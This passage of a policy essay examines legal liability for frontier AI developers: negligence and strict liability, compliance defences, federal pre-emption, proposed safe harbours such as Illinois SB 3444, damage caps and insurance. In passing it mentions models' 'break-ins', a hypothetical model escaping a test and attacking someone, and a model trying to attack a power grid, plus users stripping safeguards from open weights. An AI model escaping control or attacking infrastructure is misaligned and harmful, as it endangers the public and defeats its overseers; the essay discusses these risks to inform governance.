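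Problems also have to be found early. A fault that harms ten people a day will harm 30 if the developer finds and fixes it in three days, and about 1,800 if that takes six months. Anthropic took months to discover the first of its models' break-ins. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

Finally, the developer has to be able to withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because people will have copies on their own machines. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers often can't monitor how people use such models, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power.

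The law can't easily solve this problem either. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover modified versions of a dangerous model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone in another country with a copy on a laptop could ignore it.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model on its own website for several months. This would expose many ordinary faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. The trial would reveal less about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so a developer still needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before a release it can reverse.

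### Who pays when a careful company causes harm?

Under the law of negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If sparks from a carefully tended bonfire burn down a neighbour's shed, the person who lit it usually doesn't have to pay. Under strict liability, people have to pay for the harm however careful they were, as when a pet tiger escapes from a well-built cage and mauls a neighbour. US courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas.

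Both are part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. They think a court could conceivably treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts rarely add activities to that category. It is also unclear when a developer would have to pay for harm caused by someone who deliberately misused its model. States similarly disagree about when gun manufacturers must pay for harm from mass shootings.

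What counts as reasonable care? In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed one answer as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the probability of the loss, or more exactly, how much the precaution would reduce that probability.

Suppose a developer could install a filter for $2 million that would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The filter would prevent an expected loss of $4 million, so leaving it out is negligent. A second filter would cost $3 million and cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would prevent an expected loss of only $500,000, so the developer can reasonably leave it out.

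A developer that installs only the first filter still has a 0.2% chance of causing the disaster. If the disaster happened, the victims would bear the loss under a negligence rule, because the developer took reasonable care, but the developer would have to pay under strict liability.

Under strict liability, the second filter would still cost more than it saved, but the developer would have a reason to look for cheaper safeguards that a court wouldn't think to ask about. Strict liability would also make some releases unprofitable. If a model is expected to earn $800,000 and its remaining risk is expected to cause $1 million in harm, a developer liable for all the harm would do better not to release it.

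### Compliance as evidence of care

A developer accused of negligence might reply that it did what every other developer does. Tugboat owners tried this defence after two tugs lost barges of coal in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Weather reports would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working radio receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply receivers.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for lost cargo because their tugs lacked working radios, even though radios weren't standard in the industry. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to AI and explains that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, if a cheap test would have revealed that a model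 could help someone make a nerve agent, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors didn't run the test either.

Obeying a safety law is a better defence than following custom, but US courts don't usually treat it as a complete one. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the general principles of US law in volumes called Restatements. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* says that a person who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The later Restatement on product liability similarly says that a court should consider whether a product complied with the relevant safety rules, but may still find a compliant product defective.

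A driver who crashes in thick fog can therefore be liable even if they kept to the speed limit. In the pharmacy example, the 500 correct answers would help the developer's defence, but much less if an engineer had warned before the release that the model confused pounds with kilograms.

Breaking a safety rule usually hurts a company's legal case more than obeying one helps it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. Legislatures can change this, and Ball notes that many states have given companies defences when a federal regulator approved their products or the products met federal standards.

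### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law can make compliance a complete defence by overriding state tort law, an effect called pre-emption. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding type of device review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, arguing among other things that the design was unsafe.

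In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked these claims. Congress had forbidden states to impose safety requirements on medical devices that differed from or added to the federal ones, and the Court held that a successful lawsuit would impose such a requirement. States could still let patients sue a manufacturer that had broken the FDA's rules, but a manufacturer that had followed them was protected even if a jury would have thought a safer design was possible.

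A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine lost her forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug reached an artery. The label warned of this danger but didn't tell clinicians to avoid the method of injection that made it more likely. Congress had not expressly barred such lawsuits for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court also observed that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after release, when new risks appear.

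How closely the regulator looked also mattered. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker. The FDA had cleared it because it resembled an older device, without judging whether its design was safe, and reviews of this type took about 20 hours on average.

AI developers currently have a weak claim to the protection that Medtronic received, because none of the three state laws requires an official to approve a model. An AI developer also resembles the drug manufacturer in *Wyeth*, because it can change its safeguards after release and usually learns of new dangers before the regulator does. The FRONTIER Act would preserve states' power to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

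The Act would, however, make compliance a nearly complete defence for the verification organizations that judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had met its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, even if its judgement had been badly wrong. This might persuade cautious experts to take on the work, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless approval.

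### A safe harbour for compliant developers

Ball also wants to protect developers. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI companies every year. A company that chose to join and met a body's standards would get a safe harbour, meaning nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The safe harbour wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped from a test and attacked someone on its own.

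The main argument for a safe harbour is certainty. Without one, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would decide what reasonable care means, one unusual case at a time. Lawyers would also have a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if a smaller one was more to blame. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Since intelligence plays a part in almost everything people do, almost any misuse of AI might count as foreseeable.

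The comparison works well for ordinary fraud. It is less convincing for weapons, because a phone line only carries a chemist's instructions, while an AI model might supply them. The developer may also be the only one able to stop the model from doing so.

A safe harbour would also give companies a reason to accept audits they could otherwise refuse. To stop them from choosing the most lenient auditor, Ball would let the government revoke a private auditor's licence for negligence, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid negligent auditors. The threat may be hard to carry out, though, because officials would have to punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

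Opponents argue that such protection discourages developers from doing more than the required procedure. Suppose the certified standard doesn't mention the first filter in the earlier example. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that left the filter out could have to pay for the resulting disaster, so it would be worth spending $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $4 million. With a safe harbour against claims about misuse, the developer could save the $2 million and leave the public to bear the extra risk, unless a court would consider the omission grossly negligent.

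An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land, the developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

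OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that the bill gave companies near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Illinois enacted a different bill in July.

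SB 3444 could have shielded a developer from ordinary lawsuits if its carelessness injured 1,000 people, but not if it injured ten. Ball suggests that lawmakers could instead limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that limit, compliance might only create a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could overcome with evidence.

A presumption of this kind is also the better option for smaller harms, at least until audits improve. A developer that had passed a serious audit would start with an advantage in court, but victims could still show that it had ignored an obvious danger. The presumption should be stronger the more closely someone had examined the risk in question. If a user later caused an outbreak, a company could reasonably rely on a six-month independent study of its model's knowledge of viruses. The same study should give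 it no protection in a case about hacking, and a safety plan that nobody had checked should give it very little protection.

### Damages no company can pay

Liability gives a company less reason to prevent a disaster if it couldn't pay for the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost *L*, the company is worth *W*, and a precaution reduces the chance of the disaster by *P*, the most the precaution can save the company in expected damages is:

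*P* × (the smaller of *L* and *W*)

Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. A $1 billion precaution that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would save society an expected $50 billion, but it would save the company only $250 million, so it would be a bad investment for the company. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the company still couldn't pay for damage beyond what it is worth.

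Victims also have to show that a particular model contributed to their injury, which may be impossible if a thief never reveals how he wrote a convincing email. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements, from which other companies learn little about what courts require. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability is a useful supplement to regulation but can't replace it.

Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an accident shows that a company risked a much larger disaster whose damages it could never have paid. If a model tried to attack a power grid but caused only $1 million in damage because an engineer happened to be watching, the company might have to pay hundreds of millions. This would give companies a financial reason to take near misses seriously. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen,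 and the threat of such damages could discourage companies from reporting near misses.

Governments can also require companies to carry insurance. If insurers charge riskier companies more, companies have a reason to exceed the legal minimum. With $1 billion of cover, cutting the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5% reduces the insurer's expected cost by $5 million a year, and the insurer could pass some of that on as a lower premium. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry which found that insurers and credit-rating agencies increasingly look at how well operators manage risk overall, instead of only checking whether they meet the minimum rules.

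The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to have insurance and caps their total liability for an accident. The cap makes it more likely that money will be available quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues note, it does not limit the harm an accident does. Plant owners must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any owner's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Frontier AI companies could set up a similar fund, though there are far fewer of them to share the cost.

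Insurance works best when insurers can estimate the risk. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, unpredictable court awards left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to find it at all. Catastrophic AI risk is even harder to price because there are no past claims. If competent experts put the yearly chance of a claim anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the expected yearly cost of $1 billion of cover ranges from $10 million to $10,000. A developer looking for the cheapest policy would tend to choose the insurer with the most optimistic estimate.
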